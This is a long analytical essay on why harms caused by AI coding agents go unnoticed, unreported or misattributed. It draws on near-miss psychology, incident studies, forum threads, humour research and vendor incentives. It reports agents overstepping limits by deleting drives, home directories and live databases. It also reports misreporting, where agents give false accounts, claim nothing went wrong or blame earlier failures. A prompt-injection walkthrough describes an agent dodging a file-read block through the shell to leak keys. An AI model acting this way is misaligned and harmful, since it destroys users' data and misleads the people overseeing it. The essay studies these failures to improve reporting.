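Much of this carries over to developers with a deadline. Restoring a branch takes a minute, while writing a good bug report takes much longer. Recovering quickly can make a developer feel competent, but reporting the event means admitting that they gave an agent access to the files. Like the nurse's quick fix, the developer's leaves the cause in place. Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of sessions had at least one misalignment when the previous session in the same repository did, compared with 33.6% when the previous session had none. Unsolved causes would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult project or a developer who complains a lot.

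The comparison with nurses is imperfect. Nurses could have told someone in their own building, while developers would have to contact an outside company that may never answer. But developers are used to filing bug reports, and a public issue tracker is easier to reach than a busy hospital manager. It is unclear which difference matters more.

Even a developer with time to write a report may feel that things turned out well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students as well as NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, defined as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and clearly differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier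 options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think that anything was less likely to go wrong.

PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a later study with similar findings. In it, 142 pilots read fictional accounts of flights that took off in doubtful weather, and they treated close calls much like flights that had gone safely.

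Restoring a backup may involve little luck, in which case it isn't a near miss in Dillon and Tinsley's sense. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article about workplace safety, explains that researchers in this field distinguish "resilient" near misses, where good prevention averted the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, where luck did. The article treats these more as ways of seeing an event than as separate kinds of event. A developer who backs up every hour can fairly see a recovery as resilient. Someone who happened to copy the folder to a USB stick the day before was lucky, but may feel just as reassured.

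How people interpret a near miss affects how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. A developer who thinks "the backup worked" is closer to the first view than one who thinks "I nearly lost the thesis."

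Neither Tucker and Edmondson nor Dillon and Tinsley studied coding agents. Only the hospital study looked at whether people told others about problems; the near-miss experiments measured judgments and choices. So it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that developers who see a recovery as a success will be less likely to report it.

### Is repaired damage a harm?

Perhaps these developers are right to say nothing. The main objection to worrying about unreported harm can be set out in five steps:

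1. An event harms people only if it leaves them worse off in some lasting way.
2. A developer who has restored everything is not worse off in a lasting way.
3. The event therefore did not harm the developer.
4. The purpose of an incident report is to record harm.
5. There is therefore nothing to report.

The steps follow from one another, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

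Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, give the same version of an agent the same permissions and the same instructions to free some disk space. In both cases the agent deletes a folder of survey data. Ana restores it from last night's backup and is working again after twenty minutes. Ben has no backup and loses three months of responses.

The objection is right about their losses, since Ben clearly suffered a serious harm and Ana did not, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to record. The agent made the same mistake twice, yet a database that followed the rule would contain only Ben's case. If a hundred developers had the same experience and ninety kept backups, the database would contain ten deletions. If five more had kept backups, it would contain five, and the agent would appear twice as safe even though it had not changed.

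One could reply that Ana is worse off, because no backup can restore the twenty minutes she lost. A defender of the objection can answer that developers often lose twenty minutes to their own typing errors, and that the agent may have saved Ana two hours that morning. That is a fair point against reporting every lost twenty minutes, but small losses can add up. Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to coping with failures, and estimated the cost at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital. Session logs do not support a similar estimate for coding agents, because they miss the time that developers spend on repairs outside the session.

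A better reply is that reports can serve as evidence about the agent as well as records of harm, and for that purpose Ana's case is as useful as Ben's. The OECD's category of hazards and the AI Incident Database's rule on near harm already cover events that did no damage.

Ana and Ben gave their agents the same instructions and permissions, but real users often give theirs different ones. A user with excellent backups may deliberately let an agent run unsupervised in a disposable copy of the project, accepting the risk of a deletion. The same command may then be a much smaller mistake, or not a mistake at all. A report of a repaired deletion is therefore useful only if it includes what the user asked for and allowed.

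The third reply is that Ana's report might warn Ben, or lead the vendor to add a safeguard before he runs the command. This reply is strongest when the fault does not depend on the reporter's setup. Gemini CLI's failure to enforce deny rules put everyone who relied on them for shell commands at risk, whether or not they had a remote copy of their branches. Users also cannot be sure in advance that they are in Ana's position. In the case lifeof_jer described, the company had backups, but the agent deleted them in the same call as the database.

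The replies to this objection are weak for minor cases, such as the page that scrolls when it should have had a "next page" button. The developer lost a few minutes, an outsider would learn little about the agent's dangers, and the next user would lose no data. Many of the episodes in the 90.50% are like this. If all of them counted as harms, it would be true but uninteresting that most harms from coding agents go unreported, because hardly anyone would expect people to report such minor problems.

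The objection is also right that Ana's twenty minutes and Ben's three months should not be counted as equal harms. Yan's method avoids this because it would give the two deletions the same rating for action potential but different ratings for realized harm. The claim that most harms go unreported may likewise be true of wasted effort and repaired deletions but false of lasting damage. The session logs contain only eleven cases of lasting damage, and Tang and colleagues did not investigate whether those developers had reported them anywhere else.

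## Harm that goes unnoticed or is blamed on the user

Before anyone can report a harm from a coding agent, somebody has to notice the damage and attribute it to the agent. A developer who restores a branch that the agent deleted has done both, but many harms may go unnoticed or be blamed on something else. A leaked password may have no visible effect for months. A missing folder is easier to spot, but its owner may suspect the operating system, a colleague or their own carelessness.

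### What 290 public reports contain

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with its permission prompts switched off.) Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The count excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

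The researchers classed only a little over half of the reports (158) as incidents, meaning confirmed harm. Another 49 were exploits, where somebody had demonstrated an attack, and 83 were weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. For the 207 incidents and exploits, they recorded how the agent reacted, whether the user knew about the harm, and how far recovery was possible. Zhong and colleagues give the number of reports behind each set of percentages in an earlier version of the paper:

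| Question | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent react? (152 reports) | Carried on as if nothing had happened | 68% |
| | Acknowledged the harm and apologised | 21% |
| | Gave a false account | 11% |
| When did the user notice? (201 reports) | At once | 83% |
| | Later | 10% |
| | Never | 8% |
| Was recovery possible? (180 reports) | Yes, easily | 31% |
| | Yes, with substantial effort | 29% |
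| | Not fully | 40% |

Recovery looks much worse here than in the session logs Tang and colleagues studied, where hard-to-reverse damage made up less than 2% of episodes. People have more reason to publicly report losing files they can't get back, so the 40% doesn't represent harms in general.

A user who isn't watching each command depends on the agent's summary at the end. In one report, an agent erased a file's contents and then stated that no problems had occurred. An experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests that agents often miss damage because they lack information about what a command changed. They gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that tidies the formatting of code, also deleted or overwrote files. The agent let the damage through in ten of them. When the researchers ran the same agent on a file system they had designed to list the changed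 files after every command, it reversed the damage in eight of the 11. In the other three, the agent had the list but treated the changes as normal. For example, one script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deployment.

### Why reports understate what goes unnoticed

People who never notice a harm cannot report it, so users' reports of their own losses cannot include unnoticed harms. The 8% of reports in the table in which the user never noticed come from security researchers, and typically involve the silent theft of credentials. We therefore can't conclude from the table that about nine in ten users eventually find out.

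Suppose agents damage the files of 1,000 developers, and half of them never notice. If one in fifty of those who notice posts about it, there will be ten reports. If a researcher also finds and reports one of the unnoticed cases, a study of all 11 reports will put the unnoticed share at 9%, when it is actually 50%. Samples of public reports will nearly always understate the share of unnoticed harms, because those harms are less likely to become public than noticed ones.

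The 8% is also hard to interpret because some of these cases seem to be demonstrations in which the "affected user" was a test account. The figure depends heavily on how much security researchers publish, and it doesn't estimate how many real users have lost a key without knowing it. The 10% for users who noticed later is probably too low as well, because someone who finds the damage months afterwards may no longer connect it with the agent. Their complaint would then never enter a collection of reports about agents.

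An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers know where the defects are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement. In one task, the code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, since the balance should have been zero.

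Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had checked the code in some way, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In five cases, a participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

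The researchers planted these defects, some much harder to find than others, and participants fixed 75% of them in one task and 8% in another. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often developers miss real defects, but it shows that a confident user who has run some tests may still have missed one. Serious failures may be especially likely to go unnoticed, since participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) expected more severe failures to be harder to notice.

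### How a stolen key loses its link to the agent

One attack collected by Zhong and colleagues shows how harm can happen without the user seeing anything. The first three steps below follow their description, and the rest are a plausible continuation.

1. While working on a task, the agent reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.
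2. The instructions send the agent to a file named .env, where the project keeps its passwords and API keys. The harness's file-reading tool is not allowed to open it, so the agent prints the contents with an ordinary shell command.
3. The agent passes the keys to the attacker's server through its browser.
4. The agent completes the developer's task. The .env file is still there, the program works, and git shows no unexpected change.
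5. Six weeks later, a cloud provider sends a bill for computing that the developer never used.
6. The developer cancels the key and tries to work out how it got out. A colleague's laptop, a test server and an old chat message all contained copies.

After the fourth step, only the session log connects the theft with the agent. The developer has no reason to read the log until the bill arrives. To find the cause, they then have to suspect the agent, remember roughly when the leak might have happened, and search dozens of sessions for one command. If the developer blames the old chat message instead, nobody will record the theft as a harm from a coding agent.

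Damaged files can go unnoticed for similar reasons. In another report, the app-building service Lovable replaced a user's working function with a generic dummy to "fix" deployment errors. The errors went away, so the change looked like a success. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,184 failed agent runs, found that even within a single run, visible signs of failure typically appeared about ten steps after the decisive error.

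The Claude Code user who committed and backed up a file containing the invisible character found out days later, when git began treating the text file as binary. Yan could still trace the fault to the agent because the GitHub discussion included a controlled test of how the safety rules loaded. Few users would run such a test for one odd file. In 16 of Yan's 30 episodes, the person noticed only after damage had occurred, and no report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began.

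### Working out which program did it

Even obvious damage can be hard to attribute. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes returning to a project to find its parent folder empty. The user downloaded the project again and asked the agent to fix a build problem, and soon the folder was empty again. The user asked whether Cursor's agent, Claude Code, or a macOS process such as the search indexer had deleted the files. A staff member asked which of the two agents the user was running, because they are separate products with different safeguards.

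In a similar thread, *Cursor deletes files and folders from my Mac, including app settings*, the user lost files twice, wiped the computer, reinstalled everything and then lost files again. Wiping a computer normally erases any session logs stored on it. In both threads, staff asked to continue by email because the investigation would involve private settings and code. That is sensible, but it leaves the cause out of the public record. Both users seem to have suspected an agent because the losses were repeated, and a single loss would have been easier to blame on a faulty disk.

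An agent runs under the user's own account, so the operating system cannot tell the agent's access to a file from the user's, as Zhong and colleagues explain. In 22 of their reports, there was no record of changes to consult or undo. One Reddit user had five agents running and never found out which one was deleting the files.

Many users would ask the agent what happened, but its answer may be wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents on extending software features in stages. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with failing tests, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Some of these statements may have been true. But in stages that followed an earlier failure, the agents missed their own earlier error 94.9% of the time, so an agent's claim that a failure already existed is weak evidence that the agent didn't cause it.

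A full log makes attribution possible but not easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of one collection of runs in which several agents worked together, which identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%. Runs with a single agent may be easier to analyse.

### Users who blame themselves

A user may know which command did the damage and still blame themselves. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, one Reddit user approved each deletion without reading the prompts when an agent deleted some configuration files. Another user clicked "allow always" while Gemini CLI was installing a package, and the agent then deleted the contents of their home directory. In *Agent deleting files*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who wanted to remove one of two copies of a folder clicked "run" on a command that deleted both, and they had no backup.

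Other forum members often agree that the user is to blame. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to update a new website. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems, and destroyed his live systems, including a database with years of course records. Fortune (2026) traced this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev called the loss "a bit embarrassing because I teach Terraform" and went through his own mistakes.

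Terraform can show its planned changes before making them, but Grigorev had let the agent run both steps. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) called it "insane" to look at the plan after the changes had started. Tom's Hardware blamed "improper supervision" and noted that Claude had advised against having the two websites share infrastructure.

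A user named Tassos had a similar reception after Antigravity, Google's coding agent, wiped his D: drive while clearing a project's cache. According to Notebookcheck, many Reddit users partly blamed him for having no isolation or backups, though others asked why the agent could delete a whole drive at all. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that he was using a mode that runs commands without asking. Tassos accepted some blame but argued that "the responsibility is shared" with the maker. Some users seem to expect this criticism. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post about a wiped C: drive, argues from the start that the wipe was a safety failure "rather than a simple user error".

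Vendors' staff can reinforce the impression that the user is at fault, even when they are trying to help. In *CRITICAL*, a thread about a deleted file, Cursor's staff said that deletion without confirmation was a known issue that occurs when users let the agent run everything and leave file-deletion protection off. In *Critical incident*, they recommended restricting automatic commands, using a virtual machine for risky work and keeping backups. This is good advice, but it leaves all the work to the user. Employers may also blame a failure on user error for their own reasons.

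There is little evidence that shame keeps many developers quiet. All these accounts come from people who did post. Grigorev published his despite the embarrassment, and the OECD recorded it in *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). lifeof_jer, who blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors for the loss of a company database, also published. Nobody seems to have surveyed developers who lost data and told no one. The closest evidence is from the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), but their participants judged other people's conduct. Participants judged the human user less harshly when the scenario also included the AI's developer, while their judgments of the AI hardly changed. Forum members who think only about the user and the agent may therefore judge the user more harshly than those who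 also consider the vendor, but this is only weak evidence of how users judge themselves.

### When the user really is responsible

The critics on these forums often have a point. Someone who gives an agent access to a live database, skips the step that shows the planned changes and keeps no separate backup has taken a serious risk. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites an analysis of the terms of nine AI coding tools, which make users responsible for the correctness of the output however independently the agent worked. A developer working alone can also destroy a database with Terraform. If the same thing would have happened without an agent, counting it as a harm from coding agents is misleading, and the AI Incident Database's rules would exclude it.

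That argument works best when the user's mistake is enough to explain the damage, but often it isn't. Zhong and colleagues found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports, the model's behaviour to 168 and the harness to 218. These numbers add up to 491, so at least 100 reports involve more than one of the three. In one of the worst cases, an agent wiped over 350 GB from a drive even though the user had turned on file protection, including for files outside the project.

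Approval is also poor evidence that the user understood the command. One Codex prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands. Cursor's staff conceded in *Critical incident* that a chain can look like harmless copying but end by deleting a folder. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their experiment that leaving the final approval to users is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible. Switching off prompts is also too common to be a sign of unusual carelessness. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, though some of those clicks will have covered harmless commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

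An event can be worth reporting even when the user is fairly blamed for it. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a developer who skims and approves a model's code without noticing that it divides by zero. The program later crashes, and a student can't enrol. The developer may be responsible for the failure, but the model wrote the faulty line. Similarly, a user can be at fault for letting a deletion run even though the agent chose the command. People who use Terraform with an agent can learn from Grigorev's account to check the plan first, whoever they think was to blame.

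## Failures told as jokes

Some developers share a coding agent's failure publicly as a joke. A joke may reach far more people than a bug report, but it tends to leave out the details researchers need, and the software they use to sort posts often discards it. There is little direct evidence on how many failures researchers miss this way.

### The home-directory thread

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin posted in r/ClaudeAI, a forum for users of Anthropic's models, under the title "Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac." Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, retells the case in a series of "horror stories". By its account, the user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and the agent ran this command:

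`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first part, "rm -rf", deletes folders and their contents without a confirmation prompt. The next three items are folders in the project, but "~/" is shorthand for the user's home directory. Docker reports that the user lost project files, family photos and the stored passwords that other programs needed, and could not recover them.

The user's post was serious. Docker quotes the user as writing, "It nuked my whole Mac! What the hell?" The humour came from other people. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the agent's explanation on his blog as a quotation, without comment. It begins "I found the problem and it's really bad" and blames "the Claude Code instance", as if a different agent had caused the damage. The Replit agent's confession had circulated in a similar way five months earlier.

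More jokes followed in *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a Hacker News thread that tamnd started in mid-December with a link to the Reddit post. One commenter imagined the apology after the apocalypse: "That code launched all nuclear missiles rather than ordering lunch". Another compared the agent to a small child and wanted to be sure it "has a diaper on so that cleanup is fairly easy". A third wrote, "This is why I only use agent mode on other people's computers".

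Unlike those three comments, others in the thread describe things that happened to their writers, and these are easy to miss. In a comic list of worries about Claude, one commenter mentions having "had to change a few passwords" because the contents of a .env file had ended up in the session "a couple times". Another says the agent "once replaced a whole folder with a zip file without the git history", and adds, "Only a few hours lost though;)".

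In the longest comic story in the thread, told deadpan, a commenter gave Copilot access to an administration panel. Copilot (apparently Microsoft's office assistant rather than its coding agent) ran up thousands of dollars in charges and filled an online storage account with documents, including plans for "a massive bird cage the size of Milpitas, California".

Memes contain even less information. *MemeReaCon* (2025), a test of whether AI models understand memes in context, includes a meme captioned "Me looking at code that I wrote yesterday". A commenter advises the poster to "check your record with Cursor". The test's annotators read the meme as a programmer's self-mockery, but a viewer cannot tell whether the poster had used Cursor or, if so, whether it had done anything wrong.

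*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) gives one rough measure of how common this tone is. The researchers labelled 978 posts from Reddit and Hacker News by theme and found irony, mock enthusiasm or absurdity in 155 of them, about one in six. But they searched for the phrase "AI slop", a scornful name for low-quality AI output, so they were likely to find people already mocking it. Many of the posts also complain about reviewing colleagues' code or about management, so the figure does not show what share of failure stories are jokes.

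### What a joke does for the teller

In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) argue that people find something funny when they see it as both wrong and harmless. In one experiment, 36 students read a distasteful story about a man and his kitten. The story amused 61% of readers when the kitten seemed to enjoy the contact, but only 28% when it seemed distressed. Nearly everyone was disgusted in both cases, so the harmless version was funny even though readers also saw it as wrong.

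McGraw and Warren suggest three reasons a wrong can seem harmless: another standard permits it, the observer doesn't care much about the rule being broken, or the event feels distant. They tested the second reason with a story about a church that raffled off a large car. The story amused 92% of the students who never went to church and 62% of those who did.

This account fits the case of an agent that deletes a folder it should have left alone. The deletion is wrong whatever happens next. If the developer restores the folder, the deletion is also harmless, so the developer can see it both ways and laugh. A developer who has lost the folder for good can see only that the deletion was wrong. If the account is right, developers will joke about their own failures most often when they have repaired the damage.

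The cases above are consistent with this. The commenter with the bird-cage story said support had refunded the charges and there were backups, so "it wound up hilarious albeit irritating". The commenter with the zip file had lost only a few hours, while LovesWorkin, who had lost everything, was not joking. But these are three selected cases and could easily have turned out this way by chance.

The prediction applies only to people describing their own losses. Readers already have some distance from a stranger's loss and can laugh even when it is permanent, which may be why a wiped Mac drew so many jokes.

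A rival explanation is that developers joke mainly to cope, in which case the worst losses could produce the most jokes. People in dangerous jobs, such as ambulance crews, are known for gallows humour about deaths they could not prevent, and McGraw and Warren themselves note that humour helps people cope with anxiety, embarrassment and grief. Baltes and colleagues suggest that the sarcasm they found was a way of coping, but they did not test this. Neither they nor McGraw and Warren compared jokes about repaired damage with jokes about lasting damage.

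A joke can also protect the teller's reputation. *Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015), which reports six studies of online reviews and social media, found that being funny helps people who want to warn others, entertain them or make a good impression. A developer who has to admit to switching off the permission prompts may well need that help. Developers who expect ridicule can either joke about the failure first or keep quiet about it. When a commenter in tamnd's thread described running several agents without prompts, somebody replied, "Please post when it breaks something important so we can laugh at you". Another user of that mode expected to regret it one day but "certainly won't be complaining to the Internet".

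Programmers also tend to enjoy jokes about their work. In *With Great Humor Comes Great Developer Engagement*, Tiwari, Toady and colleagues (2023) surveyed 125 developers, and 117 said they would react positively to humour in software. The researchers recruited partly through a forum for programming humour and asked about jokes in code and documentation, not accidents. However, in one interview, a developer described using lolcommits, a tool that takes a photograph whenever someone commits a change, while colleagues struggled with an elusive bug. They later looked at the pictures together over pizza.

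### How a joke drops out of the record

A useful failure report gives the date, the tool and its version, what the agent did and what the user lost. The comment about the zip file gives a rough idea of the loss but no date or version. Its writer calls the agent only "it", and a reader can tell that this means Claude Code only from the comment above. An editor at an incident database could not tell from this comment whether the vendor had since fixed the fault or whether the same user had already reported the event elsewhere.

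Readers can ask for the details a joke leaves out. Several did after the bird-cage story and learned that a storage warning had alerted the user to the problem. But readers also answer jokes with more jokes. When another commenter in the thread wondered whether agents could run a command that would make a user's files disappear by moving them, the first replies were a more destructive version of the command and a pretend accident.

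Joking about a failure may also make a remedy less likely. McGraw and colleagues found that humorous complaints brought less sympathy and fewer solutions than serious ones, since a joke can signal that the situation is all right.

Software screens out many jokes before a human researcher sees them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience study that the OECD's monitor recorded as a single entry, searched X for signs of "scheming" and related behaviour such as deleting valuable data. It defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or makers did not intend. A cheap model first sorted the posts into four classes, with "jokes/memes that reference AI behaviour" in the second lowest. A stronger model then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and the study counted those that scored at least 5, after merging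 duplicates.

Suppose an agent deletes three years of a freelancer's invoices while tidying a project, and there is no backup. That evening the freelancer posts on X, "Asked Claude to tidy my invoices. They have never been tidier", with a skull emoji and a picture of an empty white room. The event is real, and the study's rules would probably treat the post as follows:

1. The search finds the post, because it names an AI model, includes a skull emoji (one of the listed signs of shock) and has an image.
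2. The first model rates it "low", because it is a joke about an AI system's behaviour. The researchers did tell this model, "When in doubt, rate it higher", but the post never states that the invoices are really gone. It most likely drops out at this point.
3. If it gets through, the second model has to give 0 to posts that "are clearly humorous or satirical", unless they contain credible evidence. A picture of a white room is not evidence. Another rule gives 0 to any post without a transcript, meaning a screenshot or link that shows the exchange with the AI system.
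4. A score of 0 is below the threshold of 5, so the study does not count the loss.

The missing transcript matters more here than the joke. A serious post saying that Claude had deleted the invoices, with a picture of the empty folder, should still have scored 0. The exception for credible evidence could have applied to the joke if the freelancer had attached a screenshot of the deletion command. Under these rules, a joke hides a true event mainly when the teller posts it instead of the evidence.

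Suppose someone invents a session in which Claude deletes a company's code and then asks for a pay rise, and posts a screenshot of it with the caption "Claude has gone rogue". The search finds the post, and the first model may well rate it "high" because the screenshot shows alarming behaviour. The screenshot also looks like a transcript, and deleting valuable data is on the researchers' list of examples. The post might score 5 or more without the rule on humour, but it should score 0 with it.

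The filter is therefore sensible. A fake like this takes a few minutes to make, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues list jokes and memes among the kinds of post more likely to contain doctored screenshots. Programmers do invent accidents for fun. One commenter in the Hacker News thread pretended to have an accident, announcing that they would run the command "real quick without checking what it does" and then adding, "OH MY GOD". The bird-cage story is harder to classify because the person who posted it told it as true, but it sounds invented and came with no evidence.

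*Babysitting AI Agents* used a different filter on 163,487 Reddit posts and kept 4,367 of them. The classifier had to find a specific failure that the post's author had experienced or observed, and to choose "no failure" when the case was unclear. Its instructions do not mention jokes. The invoice joke would probably fail this test because it is vague, while the zip-file comment might pass. In a check against human annotators, the classifier found an average of 66% of the examples in each category, but that figure covers posts of every kind, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handled jokes.

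If developers do joke more about damage they have repaired, filters like these will also make failures look worse on average than they are, because they will remove repaired failures more often than lasting losses.

### Whether jokes bring more failures to light

Humour may lead to more reporting overall, because people pass on funny stories. Research by McGraw and colleagues partly supports this. They reported that joking extended a complaint's reach and reduced the bad impression that complaining can make. The home-directory post spread widely. It passed 1,500 upvotes within hours, according to Docker, and the Japanese site Gigazine covered it on 16 December. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 11 posts on X about the deletion and counted them as one incident. The agent's quoted admission included the exact command, probably the most useful detail for anyone investigating the failure.

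However, that case began with a serious post whose title made the failure clear. The jokes may have made more people aware of the failure, but they did not reveal it. This kind of attention also tends to go to a few events. Of the 895 posts that scored at least 5 in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study, 155 were about eight widely shared incidents, some of which did not involve coding agents.

The effect of a joke on the public record depends on what the teller would have done otherwise. The commenter who had to change passwords would probably not have filed a report, so the joke left a public record where there might have been none. A developer who posts a meme instead of opening an issue on the vendor's tracker leaves a less useful record than the issue would have been. When the damage has been repaired, developers gain little by reporting it, so those who joke about it would probably more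 often have said nothing. Jokes may therefore increase the number of failures that people mention in public while adding few usable reports.

### A study that could decide

The humour research described above did not follow real coding-agent failures from the event to the joke. A study that did would have to start with the failures, because a collection of posts leaves out people who said nothing. Researchers could recruit developers who agree to share their session logs, search the logs for deletions and other damage, and contact each developer within a week. They would ask the developers whether they had repaired the damage, whom they had told and in what words. Raters who did not know whether the damage had been repaired would then judge which accounts were jokes. More joking after repairs would support the prediction from McGraw and Warren's theory, while more joking after lasting losses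 would favour the explanation that developers joke to cope.

Finding enough lasting losses to study would be difficult. Tang and colleagues' session logs contained 11 in 20,574 sessions, and at that rate a study would need about 187,000 sessions to find 100. Recruiting customers of data-recovery firms would be quicker, but it would miss people who immediately gave up on their files.

A vendor could test whether humour increases reporting. After users restore deleted files, the harness would randomly show them either a formal report form or a light-hearted invitation to tell the story, with both asking for the version, date and loss. If the invitation brought in a larger number of complete reports, humour would be helping. If it brought in more stories but left the questions unanswered, humour would be drawing attention to failures without adding much evidence about them.

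The effect of the filters is easier to measure. Researchers could take a hundred documented failures, write one plain post and one joking post about each with the same screenshot, and run both versions through the published screening prompts. The difference in how many pass would show how much joking lowers a post's chance of getting through.

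## What vendors and employers gain by disclosure or silence

Vendors and employers, as well as users, can make a coding agent's failure public. The vendor may have data on what its agent did, and if the failure happened at work, the employer has its own records. Both often have reasons to say nothing, but a motive to hide a failure is only weak evidence that a company hid it.

### What a vendor weighs

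Bad publicity can drive away a vendor's customers. In April 2025, Cursor's users were unexpectedly logged out, and an AI support bot blamed a login policy that did not exist. Users reportedly cancelled subscriptions afterward, according to the AI Incident Database. The failure was in customer service rather than the coding agent, and some users may have left because of the logouts themselves. Amazon has more at stake because it both uses and sells coding agents. GeekWire remarks that this makes any story about outages caused by AI "particularly unwelcome".

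Vendors also have reason to be cautious about liability, because a customer's lawyers can quote a public admission of blame for lost data. Disclosure can also attract regulators. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and entered other systems.

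Above all, a vendor that discloses a failure can give its own account before somebody else does. It can also warn other users, and may receive better bug reports in return. Disclosure may also earn trust, as Replit's chief executive presumably hoped when he apologised within days.

Suppose a vendor expects to lose $100,000 in subscriptions and staff time if it discloses a failure, and $1 million if the story reaches a newspaper some other way. If those are the only costs, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a leak is below one in ten. The figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that a self-interested vendor has more reason to disclose failures that are more likely to leak. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, that company may find out and talk, whereas the story of a deleted folder that its developer restored will probably never reach a newspaper.

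### How a vendor can keep a failure quiet

Vendors' terms of service are the best-documented means of discouraging reports. The analysis of nine AI coding tools' terms mentioned earlier found that they make users responsible for the output. Users can still post about a loss, but the terms reduce what they can hope to get by complaining to the vendor.

A vendor also controls its own issue tracker. GitHub lets a tracker's owner label and close reports, and run a program that closes any report with no recent activity. Closed reports stay readable, but GitHub's default list shows only open ones. A report of deleted files can therefore drop off that list because the user has restored the files and stopped replying. That alone is not evidence of concealment, since the program closes inactive reports whatever their subject. Public trackers are among the best evidence that vendors don't hide everything.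 They supplied all of Yan's episodes and most of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

Private help and refunds leave less of a trace. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code destroyed Alexey Grigorev's live systems and that support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS) helped him get his data back. Outsiders know this because Grigorev wrote about his case. If he hadn't, the support staff would have had no obvious reason to publish it, and customer confidentiality would have been a good reason not to. Nobody outside the vendors can count the customers who accepted a repair or refund and said nothing publicly.

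Vendors can see usage data that outsiders cannot. After the source code of Claude Code leaked, Scientific American reported that developers had found code that appears to scan users' prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user was negative. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A vendor could use such a log to estimate how often sessions go wrong, although an angry user has not necessarily lost anything. Developers also found code that removes Anthropic-specific names, including "Claude Code", from work in public repositories. Where that code is active, outsiders cannot easily tell which changes the agent made, so they cannot reliably count its failures or successes.

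A vendor can also describe a failure as "user error". The phrase may be accurate, but it moves attention from the agent to the person who gave it access. Amazon used the phrase to explain an outage at AWS, its cloud business.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on cloud services. Two months later, the Financial Times published an account based on four people familiar with the matter, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises. By this account, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which Cost Explorer ran.

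AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, though AWS normally requires it. A senior employee told a newspaper that two outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". One reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant.

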